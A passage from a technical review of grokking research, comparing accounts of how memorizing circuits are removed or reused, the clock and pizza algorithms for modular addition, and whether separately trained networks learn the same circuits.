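| Lazy to rich (Kumar and colleagues) | Learned features come to determine the output | The early fit disappears as its features change | Yes, since the useful features form late |
| Three stages (Tian) | Same | The output layer's fit to random features is temporary | New features, but in the same neurons |
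| Representation and readout (Chou and colleagues) | Gradual, as the readout's bias towards training examples fades | Not specified | Mostly no, since features improve from early on |
| Training without the scaling direction (Prieto and colleagues) | No memorized solution to take over from | Nothing to remove | Does not arise |
| Kernel machine (Mallinar and colleagues) | No lasting predictor to displace | Every predictor is discarded | No, one matrix changes gradually |

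Much of this is compatible with the two-circuit account. Kumar and colleagues match the memorizing circuit to the lazy regime and the generalizing circuit to the rich regime. Tian presents the three-stage theory as a foundation for the circuit-efficiency hypothesis. On these readings, the two-circuit account describes what the network computes, while these theories describe how its weights change.

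They disagree about why the change happens. Kumar and colleagues reject the claim that the generalizing solution replaces the memorizing one because it needs a smaller norm, and their network trained on addition modulo 23 supports them. Its norm rose, and larger logits can't explain the rise because the network was trained on squared error, which sets a target for each output. The networks that Prieto and colleagues trained with the modified softmax are a weaker counterexample. Their logits could keep growing, so the generalizing circuit might still have produced larger logits than a memorizing circuit of the same norm.

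Ungrokking counts against the lazy-to-rich account, which gives no obvious reason for a network to lose good features when its dataset shrinks. The circuit efficiency account does give a reason. Tian's alternative explanation is that with too few examples, the peaks of E no longer correspond to waves.

Changing the learning rate could distinguish between these two explanations. Near the smallest workable dataset, Tian found that the learning rate affected which solution a network reached. On addition modulo 127 with 20% of the table, rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to waves, while 0.005 led to a solution that didn't generalize. Relative efficiency doesn't depend on the learning rate, so if a higher rate made ungrokking set in at a larger dataset size, that would favour Tian's explanation. Repeating the experiment without weight decay would also help, since the efficiency theory gives no reason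 to expect ungrokking without some pressure on the weights.

None of this establishes whether a network ever contains two mechanisms at once. Restricted and excluded loss can look like evidence of two mechanisms even when there is only one, because they split the logits, and a single mechanism's logits can be split too. A useful control would be to compute both losses for Mallinar and colleagues' kernel machine. If restricted loss fell and excluded loss rose there as well, the same curves in a transformer would not be evidence of two circuits.

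Distinguishing two competing circuits from a single changing mechanism requires examining the weights at a checkpoint where test accuracy is still low. Finding one set of weights that produces correct answers on both training and unseen examples by itself, and another that does so only on training examples, would support competition between circuits. If every deletion that destroyed the memorized answers also destroyed the developing waves, a single changing mechanism would be the better description. Sparse parity comes closest to showing two separate sets, since the neurons that dominate before and after the transition are largely different. In modular addition, most neurons end up carrying waves, so the search would have to separate weights within each neuron.

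## Is the memorizing circuit removed, kept or reused?

Memorization is easier to find when some of the training answers are wrong. If a network learning addition modulo 97 is trained on the wrong answer 20 + 30 = 71, it can reproduce that answer only by memorizing it, because its generalizing circuit would answer 50. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues used wrong answers to find out which neurons memorize and what happens to them.

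### Memorizing and generalizing at once

The main networks in one study had 500 neurons, each of which squares its input. The study trained them on half the table for addition modulo 97, after replacing 35% of the training labels, about 1,650, with random numbers. Without weight decay, a network reproduced nearly all its training labels, including the wrong ones, and also got nearly all the unseen sums right. The memorizing circuit was therefore still present even though the generalizing circuit now produced the answers to unseen sums.

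To separate the two, Doshi and colleagues scored each neuron by how periodic its weights were. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the sizes of the waves that make up a list of weights, the score is

Σ uᵢ⁴ / (Σ uᵢ²)²

The score is 1 if a single wave makes up the whole list, and 1/97 if all 97 components are equally large. In networks trained without weight decay, the neurons formed two groups, one with high scores and one with low scores.

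They then deleted neurons one at a time. When they started with the least periodic neurons, accuracy on the wrong labels fell steadily, while accuracy on unseen sums and correctly labelled training examples stayed high. When they started with the most periodic, accuracy on unseen sums fell, and accuracy on the wrong labels lasted much longer.

In that second experiment, accuracy fell sooner on the correctly labelled training examples than on the wrongly labelled ones. By the end of training, the less periodic neurons therefore mainly stored the wrongly labelled examples, whose labels the rule could not produce, rather than storing the whole training set equally well.

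Some "memorizing" neurons also contributed slightly to the generalizing circuit. In networks with little or no weight decay, the less periodic neurons helped cancel the unwanted waves that squaring produces. Deleting these neurons hardly affected accuracy on unseen sums, but it did affect the test loss.

### What weight decay does to the stored answers

Weight decay changed which answer the networks gave to the wrongly labelled examples.

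| | No weight decay | Weight decay of 5 | Weight decay of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels the network reproduces | Nearly all | Some | Almost none |
| Accuracy on unseen sums | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Logits on wrongly labelled examples | Wrong label ahead | About level | True answer far ahead |
| Effect of deleting the most periodic neurons first | Wrong labels survive for a long time | More wrong labels reappear | Slight rise near the end |

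The middle column shows the generalizing circuit taking over without the memorizing one being removed. With a weight decay of 5, the network gave the true answer to many examples it had been trained to get wrong. But deleting the most periodic neurons brought some of the wrong labels back, so the weights still contained them. With a weight decay of 15, very few came back. This is close to a direct test of removal, and the result depends on the strength of the weight decay.

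The generalizing circuit also took over before the memorizing one was removed. With regularization, the networks first reached high accuracy on both the training set and unseen sums. Later, training accuracy dropped suddenly from 100% to about 65%, the share of labels that were correct. With clean labels, the removal would not change training accuracy, because both circuits give the same answers.

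Doshi and colleagues conclude that weight decay converts memorizing neurons into generalizing ones, because networks trained with stronger decay had fewer neurons with low periodicity scores. But this comparison does not follow individual neurons, and the score does not depend on the size of the weights, so a neuron that had shrunk almost to nothing could still count as periodic. Merrill and colleagues did follow individual neurons on sparse parity, and most of them shrank towards zero. It is still unclear how much of the removal in modular addition comes from neurons being converted and how much from neurons shrinking.

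Batch normalization, a layer that rescales each neuron's output using a multiplier learned during training, had a different effect. In networks trained on 65% of the table with 20% wrong labels, the periodicity scores were much the same with or without this layer. However, the multipliers were larger for the periodic neurons and smaller for the less periodic ones, which weakened their output. The less periodic neurons remained even in networks that fit none of the wrong labels, so someone who looked only at the outputs could easily think these neurons were gone.

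### Leftovers that appear only on unfamiliar inputs

A leftover circuit might also produce the same output as the generalizing one on every familiar input, so it would have no visible effect until the network received an unusual input. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes what may be an example.

In one experiment, 270 small transformers learned to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. The true strings were all properly nested, such as (()()), and so had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The false strings all had unequal numbers. A network could therefore succeed either by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of these two kinds.

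The unfamiliar test used 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, such as ")(". A network that counts brackets should answer "true" for all of them, and one that checks nesting should answer "false" for all of them. Eighteen networks instead answered "true" if the first bracket was an opening one and "false" otherwise.

This *first-symbol heuristic* could not explain their success on familiar strings, because it gets all the true strings right but only half of the false ones, for an accuracy of 75%. Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic comes from a *vestigial circuit*, a mechanism that was useful early in training and that the network later learned to suppress, but only on familiar strings.

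Saved checkpoints give this some support. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting brackets had apparently gone through a stage when they judged the unfamiliar strings by the first symbol. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 ended up using this heuristic. All 60 trained with weight decay ended up counting.

Nobody has located the vestigial circuit, though, and suppression is not the only possible explanation. A network could instead use the rule "true if the numbers are equal and the first bracket is an opening one", which gives the right label for every training string. The numbers are always equal in the unfamiliar strings, so its answer there would depend only on the first bracket. It would behave exactly like the 18 without suppressing anything.

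On either explanation, only networks trained without weight decay kept a check that they did not need for familiar strings. This fits the idea that weight decay removes parts that add to the weight penalty but no longer reduce the loss. But 12 of the 30 networks without weight decay also ended up counting, so the heuristic can disappear without it. These networks also kept a shortcut, whereas the question in grokking is what happens to memorized examples.

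Weight decay did not remove everything unhelpful, either. Some networks with two or three layers had attention heads that tracked the nesting but made the network worse at rejecting badly nested strings, and these heads were more common with weight decay. When Li and colleagues replaced every head's attention pattern with a uniform one, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on unfamiliar strings often changed a lot. Testing an ablation only on familiar inputs can therefore fail to reveal a leftover component that affects accuracy on other inputs.

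### Memorization that runs through the generalizing circuit

In *Reason to Rote*, Du and colleagues found that memorization can depend on the generalizing circuit. They trained small transformers from scratch to add four-digit numbers and to answer two-step questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" In their main experiments, 5% of the labels were wrong. If Adam's mentor is Drew and Drew has a crush on Helen, the *bridge entity* is Drew and the answer is Helen.

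By step 4,000, the addition network gave the true answer to almost all the wrongly labelled sums, although it had never seen those answers in training. It began to reproduce the wrong labels only after step 5,000.

Even then, the network still computed the true answers. Du and colleagues applied the network's output weights to its internal values after each layer, a technique called the *logit lens*, to see which first digit it would give at that point. One layer before the end, this gave the true digit for about 50% of the wrongly labelled sums and the memorized digit for about 10%. After the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. The network seems to work out the true answer and then override it with the memorized one in the last layer.

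The question-answering task allowed a test of whether memorization needs the earlier computation. In principle, a memorized answer does not require the bridge entity, because the network could link the question directly to the wrong name. To erase the bridge entity, Du and colleagues:

1. trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to identify the bridge entity from the residual stream at a given layer
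2. removed the directions that the probe relied on
3. repeated these steps until a new probe was right less than 10% of the time, where guessing among 20 people would give 5%
4. put the altered values back into the network and measured the probability of its original answer.

This considerably reduced the probability of the memorized answers, especially at layer 2, but had a larger effect on correct answers to unseen questions. Memorization apparently used the bridge entity but depended on it less than reasoning did.

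The controls were a little weak. Du and colleagues compared erasing the bridge entity with removing either one random direction or the average direction for all bridge entities. A probe that distinguishes 20 people can use many directions at once, so erasing the bridge entity probably removed more information than either control. Memorization may therefore have suffered partly from general damage to the model.

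The addition network gives more specific evidence of reuse. For the wrongly labelled example 3536 + 4028 = 6108, the most influential neuron initially responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000, a range that includes the true answer, 7564. After memorization, it still generally responded strongly to sums in that range, but its output for this example had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18. Du and colleagues call such changes *outlier heuristics*. When they restored the earlier outputs of the neurons in the higher layers, the network lost most of its memorized answers but still solved unseen sums.

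Much of such a memory consists of small changes to a circuit that is still in use, so erasing the memory does not require dismantling a separate circuit. In the networks of Doshi and colleagues, the memorizing neurons were much more separate. One likely reason is that these networks had only one hidden layer, so they had no intermediate answer for a later layer to override. They also had seven times the share of wrong labels.

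In grokking, networks begin memorizing before they have a finished rule to build on. They may have a rough one, since Swaroop extracted mostly correct phases from networks at that stage. It is unknown whether those networks used the phases to memorize their examples. *Reason to Rote* does not settle this, because its networks learned the rule first and memorized afterward.

### Extra parts that the circuit needed

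A circuit can also lose parts without losing any memorized answers. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, found this in a graph neural network, which processes information by passing it between connected points, or nodes. The task was to find the shortest distance from a starting node. The Bellman–Ford algorithm does this by repeatedly updating each node's estimate:

new estimate for v = smallest value of (estimate for neighbour u + length of the link from u to v)

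The network had 18,240 connections, but the final circuit needed only 10, the theoretical minimum. With only those 10, the test loss was 0.0545, compared with 0.0578 for the full network. With those 10 removed, the test loss was about 21,900.

The network solved new graphs after about 1,000 epochs, at almost the same time as its training loss levelled off. The 10 connections in its final circuit did not work by themselves until about epoch 3,000. The circuit He, Jenne and colleagues found had 73 connections at epoch 1,000 and 31 at epoch 2,000. Four more networks with different initial weights also generalized before their final circuits did.

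An additional penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values probably caused this reduction. Weight decay has less effect on a weight as the weight shrinks, but this penalty pushes the weight toward zero at a constant strength until it gets there.

A second version of the network shows what some of the extra connections did. In this version, each node had to compare its own estimate with the best one from its neighbours. The final circuit took the smaller of two numbers by computing

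min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y)

For x = 7 and y = 5, this gives 7 − 2 = 5. At epoch 10,000, the circuit had 20 connections, including some that did part of this comparison but later disappeared. By about epoch 18,000, 17 connections were enough. The missing connections had been part of the generalizing circuit, and the network now did the same computation with fewer.

This affects how to interpret the restricted loss in modular addition, which is calculated using only the key frequencies of the finished network. If an early generalizing circuit also needed frequencies that the network later dropped, its restricted loss would be high even though it worked. Some of the apparent removal of memorization during cleanup could then be the generalizing circuit becoming more compact. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because the modular addition network still failed on unseen sums when cleanup began,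 whereas the graph network had already generalized.

The connections left after grokking can be useful even without their trained weights. Minegishi and colleagues took networks that had grokked, deleted the smallest weights, and reset the others to their initial values. When they retrained these reduced networks on modular addition, training and test accuracy rose almost together. Connections selected before the original network generalized did not work as well. Neither matching the size of the initial weights nor deleting the same number of weights by other methods removed the delay in test accuracy.

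A good selection of connections therefore emerges at about the time the network generalizes, which gives some support to the view that the generalizing circuit is newly built. But only the arrangement is new, since the connections were there from the start and their initial weights were a good enough starting point.

### Does easier unlearning mean separate circuits?

*Machine unlearning* means removing the influence of chosen training examples without retraining the network from scratch. This should be easier if the network stores individual examples separately from its general knowledge. In *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2025) tested unlearning on networks that classify photographs into ten categories. They tried to make each network forget 15% or 50% of the training images in two of the categories, both at an early checkpoint and after a late rise in test accuracy.

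One of their methods trains the network to match its earlier outputs on the images it should keep and to depart from them on the others. For the larger type of network and 15% of the images, the results were:

| | Early checkpoint, before | Early checkpoint, after | Late checkpoint, before | Late checkpoint, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images to forget | 86.3% | 85.4% | 100% | 79.5% |
| Images to keep | 79.3% | 78.5% | 100% | 89.7% |
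| Test images | 73.7% | 73.1% | 80.7% | 81.9% |

The late network distinguished much better between the two groups, but it still lost about 10 percentage points on the images it was meant to keep. The 79.5% result is fairly reasonable, because a network that had never seen the forgotten images would also get many of them right.

Liang and Li attribute the difference to less entangled representations in the late network. The gradients for the two groups of images pointed in almost the same direction in the early network, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, compared with 0.426 in the late one. A measure of how similarly the network represented the two groups fell from 0.459 to 0.129.

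These comparisons provide little evidence about memorizing and generalizing circuits. The early checkpoint classified only about 79% of its training images correctly, so it had not memorized its training set. At that stage, nearly all images may push the weights towards the same general improvements, which alone would make their gradients similar. The late checkpoint had fitted every training image, and its remaining gradients were probably more specific to each image.

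The late network is also an odd example of removal because it presumably still memorized a good deal, getting 100% of its training images right but only about 81% of the test images. A better comparison would use a checkpoint where the network had fitted its training set but test accuracy had not yet recovered. Liang and Li partly address this by testing one unlearning method throughout a training run. Accuracy on the forgotten images stayed close to accuracy on the other images until the late rise, then fell well below it.

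Even so, they separated one set of images from another. The network would use the generalizing circuit, and any memorizing circuit, for both sets. Better unlearning is consistent with the network storing individual images more separately, but it doesn't show that the network has stopped storing them.

They found a similar advantage in the language model Phi-1.5 for examples they call "locally grokked", whose loss hardly changed after the first 20 epochs. The model as a whole did not grok, and learning examples early is not delayed generalization.

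### When removal is likely

Removal is most likely when the rule covers every training example and training keeps penalizing unneeded weights. The memorized answers are then redundant, and removing them does not raise the training loss. Wrong labels are a harder test because forgetting them does raise the loss. Weight decay removed them anyway, which is fairly strong evidence that it can remove memorized answers even when the loss rises as a result. The wrong labels survived under weaker decay, but this is less informative about ordinary grokking, where there are no wrong labels to memorize.

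The amount of training data also matters. When Doshi and colleagues trained networks on plenty of data, some gave the true answer to a share of the mislabelled examples, even without explicit regularization. Networks with 5,000 neurons instead of 500 did not, perhaps because they had more room to memorize.

The type of regularization also matters. In one-layer transformers and deeper multilayer perceptrons, only weight decay made the networks ignore all the wrong labels. With batch normalization, the deeper perceptrons still memorized them. Too much weight decay destroys the generalizing circuit as well. At a strength of 20, the 500-neuron networks learned to add and then fell to chance on both training and unseen sums as their weights shrank towards zero. This happened only with certain kinds of neuron, such as those that square their input, and certain optimizers, such as Adam.

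The memorizing circuit is more likely to persist without weight decay, but few experiments have measured this directly with clean labels. *When Data Falls Short* disputes the idea that networks generalize because weight decay removes the memorizing circuit, since its networks grokked without weight decay. But that result does not establish whether the networks still stored the memorized answers.

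Memorized content in a network that has grokked is not necessarily left over from before the transition. Memorization can return when the dataset shrinks, as in ungrokking. New memorization can also accompany the late collapse that *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* describes. In one multilayer perceptron that collapsed this way, the weights contained abnormal patterns, some of which corresponded to particular training examples.

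## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same generalizing circuit?

A description of one grokked network helps explain another only if their circuits are similar at some level. *A Toy Model of Universality* distinguishes *strong universality*, in which networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits, from *weak universality*, in which they follow the same principles but differ in the details.

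Strong universality fails in modular addition, because the five runs of Nanda and colleagues' main design ended up with different key frequencies. A researcher could account for this by looking for the same clock algorithm at other frequencies, but some networks seem to add in a different way.

### The pizza algorithm

The pizza algorithm also places a and b on a dial, but it finds the point halfway between them, usually inside the circle, instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour dial, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 8 + 10 all equal 6, because 18 wraps around to 6. The midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line from 3 through the centre to 9. Every possible sum has its own line through the centre, and the wedges around these lines give the algorithm its name.

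For frequency k, let w = 2πk/p as before, and let

F = |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|

Zhong and colleagues describe the two algorithms as follows.

| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Embed a and b | Two points on a circle | Same |
| Combine them | Multiply coordinates to add the angles | Average the two points |
| Get the angle of the sum | Already done | Double the angle of the midpoint |
| Logit for c | cos(w(a+b−c)) | F · cos(w(a+b−c)) |

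The midpoint's coordinates are

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

so its direction gives half the summed angle, and it moves towards the centre as a and b move apart. To double the angle, the network can use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for ReLU neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The pizza algorithm therefore doesn't need attention to multiply anything.

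Yip and colleagues point out that Zhong and colleagues checked the doubling step in their transformers only by running the MLP on every input. Zhong and colleagues did trace that step through the weights of a simpler network without attention. In that network, the combined output of the 44 neurons for one frequency closely followed a wave at twice the midpoint's angle.

The pizza algorithm is weak when a and b are on opposite sides of the dial, because F is then close to zero. On a 12-hour dial, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 have different sums but the same midpoint, the centre. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p is odd, but for p = 59 the pairs furthest apart have an F of only 0.027.

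Using several frequencies helps, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network's embedding, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. They report two accuracies for its three main circles together, 91.4% and 99.7%.

This network also had three extra circles on which nearly opposite pairs were close together. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these circles formed early to compensate for weaknesses in the main circles and later became redundant. In an early checkpoint of a similar network, removing one such circle cut accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. In the finished network, the extra circles were still visible in the embedding but had little effect on the answers, so weight decay had evidently not removed every part that the network no longer needed.

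### Which algorithm does a network use?

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other, which they call Model A, had constant attention, so it just added up the information from both positions. Model A is the pizza network, although one sentence in the paper reverses the labels.

They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart:

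- **Gradient symmetry** compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. If only the average of the two embeddings matters, the responses are identical and the score is 100%. Multiplication generally makes them differ. Model A scored 99.37% and the network with ordinary attention 33.36%.
- **Distance irrelevance** measures how much the right answer's logit still varies among pairs with the same a−b, as a share of its variation over all pairs. The factor F makes the logit depend on a−b, so a pizza network should score low. Model A scored 0.17 and the other network 0.85.

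They also fitted both formulas to Model A's logits, keeping one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%.

The wrong formula can fit rather well, as the 75% shows, so this kind of evidence calls for caution. Even if a network followed the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula would explain 8/π², or 81%, of the variance in its logits. The clock formula explained 95% in the main network of Nanda and colleagues, which is too much for a network that follows only the pizza formula. But it explained only 71–74% in their three networks trained with dropout, so some of those may have followed the pizza formula.

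The factor F also complicates the measurement of memorization. Restricted loss keeps only the waves in a+b, which amounts to replacing F with its average, 0.64. A pizza network would look like a clock. Excluded loss removes those waves and would leave

(F − 0.64) · cos(w(a+b−c))

This remainder still favours the right answer for the 56% of pairs closest together on the dial, and counts against the right answer for the rest. It belongs to the generalizing circuit, but the method would count it as memorization. Excluded loss is therefore a less reliable test of whether memorization has been removed in a pizza network than in a clock network.

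### How attention affects the choice

To see when networks switch algorithms, Zhong and colleagues mixed learned attention, weighted by α, with constant attention, weighted by 1 − α. Among one-layer transformers whose embeddings formed clean circles, those with a low α mostly learned the pizza algorithm and those with a high α mostly learned the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them.

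Wider networks switched at a higher α. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention. After several tries, they also trained a very wide transformer with fully learned attention that learned the pizza algorithm. It scored 99.5% on gradient symmetry and 0.156 on distance irrelevance. The architecture therefore makes one algorithm more likely but does not guarantee it.

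The algorithm can apparently also change during training. In one transformer with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early and gradually faded. An early description of that network would have become inaccurate later in training, even though both algorithms solve the task.

These comparisons leave out most of the networks. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, had clean circular embeddings. The others showed lines or looping curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain. McCracken and colleagues attribute the loops to how they were plotted. If the two axes show waves of different frequencies, the points form a loop instead of a circle, even when the network uses ordinary circles. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhong and colleagues' criterion for circular embeddings checks each axis separately, so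 a network with clean waves would pass however the axes were paired.

### Is the clock real?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock does not occur naturally and that transformers with either kind of attention use the same algorithm. They downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had compared and, in each, examined the inputs to a group of neurons that shared a frequency. In both networks the inputs formed a filled disc, as the midpoints of pairs do, and two coordinates accounted for more than 99% of the variation. If attention had already added the angles, the inputs would have formed a circle, with one point for each sum.

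They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair (a, b) made each neuron most active. The distributions of these pairs were very similar for constant and ordinary attention, differing by about 0.03 on a scale where 0 means identical.

Both differed much more, by 0.17 to 0.20, from networks without attention that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. In those networks, the neurons' inputs formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. On a torus, the positions of a and b stay separate, so opposite pairs don't collapse onto one point. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues consider the torus part of the same family because adding the coordinates of the two points turns it into the disc.

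Their case against the clock is weaker than their case for similarity. They prove that the inputs must form a disc or a torus, but the proof assumes that every neuron receives the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. That assumption already rules out the clock, so the argument depends on how well real neurons fit it. They report that a few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also received waves in a+b, so attention did some of the multiplying.

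The disc also has to be reconciled with what Zhong and colleagues found in the same saved network. The network's distance irrelevance was 0.85, and its accuracy still did not depend on a−b when they kept only one circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues plotted only one of this network's frequencies, and others may work differently. They also repeated Zhong and colleagues' two measurements on many networks. The results for constant and ordinary attention overlapped, but the averages differed clearly, especially for gradient symmetry.

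The clock and pizza algorithms are probably two ends of a range. The main network Nanda and colleagues studied was a mixture, since attention did the multiplication for only two of its five key frequencies. Zhong and colleagues also thought such mixtures were likely.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues argue that clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. They compare the networks at a more abstract level, where it doesn't matter how each one combines its inputs.

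The theorem lets us recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it down to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both sets. Each set is a *coset*, a set of evenly spaced numbers with the same remainder. A network could add modulo 91 by working out the sum's remainders for 7 and 13 separately, then finding the number that is in both cosets.

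A prime modulus has no smaller factors to build exact cosets from, so McCracken and colleagues define an **approximate coset** as a run of adjacent numbers on the dial of one frequency. At frequency 14 with p = 113, adding 8 moves the hand almost exactly one full turn, so the nearest neighbours of 50 are 42 and 58, followed by 34 and 66. A neuron tuned to this frequency responds similarly to all of them. At frequency 35, the nearest neighbours of 50 are 8 and 92. Each frequency leaves a different set of candidates, and only the right answer is at the centre of every set.

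This suggests how many frequencies a network should need. The exact theorem splits n into at most log₂ n parts, because n can't have more prime factors than that. McCracken and colleagues' rule for random frequencies also grows logarithmically. With slightly more than ln n frequencies, there is at least a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by about 16% of its own score. That means 5 frequencies for n = 59 and 9 for n = 4,999. These numbers are rough because the derivation approximates the cosine.

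McCracken and colleagues found the same trend in real networks. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, whether or not the modulus was prime, both in networks without attention (moduli from 3 to 4,999) and in transformers (moduli from 7 to 4,013). They also trained networks with one to four layers under many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, then replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves. Accuracy stayed at 100% over much of the range of settings. In the deeper layers of transformers, the fit needed waves in a+b as well as waves in a and b separately.

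Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding are a clear exception, as they learn nearly all the n/2 available frequencies. Adding either an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful. This probably explains why the two-layer networks of He and colleagues kept a much larger share of the frequencies than the transformer of Nanda and colleagues. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why the reduction happens.

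The best evidence that cosets matter comes from addition modulo 66, where some frequencies produce exact cosets. Every type of network favoured those frequencies. But across composite moduli in general, networks often learned only one such frequency and combined it with others that produce no exact cosets, so they did not match the exact theorem.

The claim that all these networks use *approximate* cosets adds little to the observation that neurons compute waves and networks combine several frequencies. The definition of an approximate coset allows a run of any length, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron that computes a wave satisfies their theorem. The claim is still useful because it predicts how the number of frequencies grows.

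Most of these experiments also used at least half of the addition table for training, and many used 90%. With so much data, many of the networks probably generalized without a long delay, so their agreement is evidence about networks that have learned to add, and only indirectly about networks that grokked.

### The dispute over permutations

The numbers from 0 to p − 1 form a *group* under addition modulo p. A group is a set whose members combine by a fixed rule and each have an inverse that undoes them. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order usually matters.

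*A Toy Model of Universality* proposes an algorithm that would work for any finite group. The algorithm uses a *representation*, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each member a of the group so that multiplying the matrices for two members gives the matrix for their combination.

1. The embedding looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The neurons multiply them to get ρ(ab), the matrix of the combination.
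3. For each possible answer c, the network multiplies ρ(ab) by the matrix of c's inverse. The logit is the trace of the result, the sum of the numbers on its diagonal.

If c is the correct answer, the result is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case of this method.

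In a network trained on the 120 rearrangements of five objects, two representations explained 85% of the variance in the logits. One records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other uses 4 × 4 matrices. The study found the same general pattern in seven groups. But networks trained on the five-object task with 50 different random seeds varied in which representations they used and how many. The researchers took these results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

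Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but came to a different conclusion. They analyzed 128 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects and 100 trained on six. The inputs to nearly all the neurons took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of some subgroup, a smaller group inside the full one. One such coset contains the 24 rearrangements that send object 1 to position 5.

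A neuron can use these cosets without multiplying matrices, by adding a number that depends on the coset of a to another that depends on the coset of b. Training sets these numbers so that they cancel exactly when the combination sends object 1 to position 5. If the neuron fires, the combination doesn't send object 1 to position 5. The 25 pairs of object and position are together enough to identify any rearrangement.

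Much of the evidence fits both accounts. The trace of one of the 4 × 4 matrices equals the number of objects its permutation leaves in place, minus one. In the matrix account, the logit for c therefore depends on how many objects c sends to the same positions as ab does. In the coset account, the network counts the cosets that c and ab share, which is an equivalent count.

The hidden activations don't settle the question either, because a simple change of coordinates converts the 25 yes-or-no facts about objects and positions into the 16 matrix entries and a constant, and back. This would explain how *A Toy Model of Universality* recovered the matrices almost perfectly from the activations while Stander and colleagues found no sign that the neurons multiplied them.

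Stander and colleagues also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which kept accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss. They argue that the matrix account does not predict this. But the same substitution kept accuracy at 100% in He and colleagues' modular addition network, whose neurons do produce products, so the absolute value may simply be better than ReLU for computing products.

Each neuron takes only a few distinct values, which is stronger evidence because the matrix account gives no reason to expect it. Stander and colleagues also found that circuits based on the same subgroup could correspond to different representations in different runs. Under the matrix account, these would be different circuits, although they behave identically. For permutations, cosets probably better describe what individual neurons do, while matrices still describe the logits correctly.

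Agreement between networks looks stronger in their embeddings. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, used the symmetry of the five-object task to calculate which parts of the 120-dimensional embedding space a network should use. The calculation left two candidate subspaces, each with 16 dimensions. All 20 networks they trained settled on the same one, which the coset circuit also uses.

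These results are much more uniform than those from the 50 seeds in *A Toy Model of Universality*. That study counted representations with even a very weak influence on the logits, which may explain part of the difference. The initial weights can also change the outcome. When Jeong and colleagues gave the other candidate a small head start, 3 of 10 networks learned it, and with a slightly larger head start all 10 did.

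They also tested whether this shared space affects learning by restricting the embeddings to it from the start. The median time to generalize fell from 64,050 steps to 150. Networks restricted to a random space of the same size could not fit their training examples. In ordinary training, however, 8 of the 20 networks ended with only 33–58% of the embedding's squared norm in the predicted space and still generalized fully.

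### The level at which circuits agree

The circuits are most alike in which properties of the inputs they use. Networks that add represent numbers as positions on a few circles, and most networks that combine permutations track where each object goes. The structure of the task largely determines these properties, which is why Jeong and colleagues could calculate them before training. How the networks combine the inputs varies more, depending on attention, width and whether the network adds the two embeddings or keeps them separate. The particular frequencies and neurons depend on the random seed.

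Weak universality therefore holds for these tasks if "the same principles" means the same kind of features, but not if it means the same sequence of operations. A researcher who had studied one addition network could expect to find circles and single-frequency neurons in another, but would still have to find the new key frequencies and test whether the logits contain F before using restricted and excluded loss.

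The level at which networks agree also requires the most prior knowledge of the task. Jeong and colleagues' calculation needs the group's complete multiplication table, and their predicted space is undefined for tasks without algebraic structure. Even for a group task, the predicted space was no more useful than a random one when the inputs first passed through an ordinary encoder.

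## Does the replacement account hold for tasks other than arithmetic?

The replacement account holds only partly for tasks other than arithmetic. When a transformer learns to combine two stored facts, a generalizing circuit takes over from memorized answers, but part of that circuit exists before the network generalizes. In in-context learning, where a model uses examples in the prompt, a more general mechanism often gives way to a less general one.

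### Two-hop reasoning

Two-hop questions, like the ones Du and colleagues used, combine two facts. To complete "Barack's wife was born in", a network needs to know that Barack's wife is Michelle, the bridge entity, and that Michelle was born in 1964.

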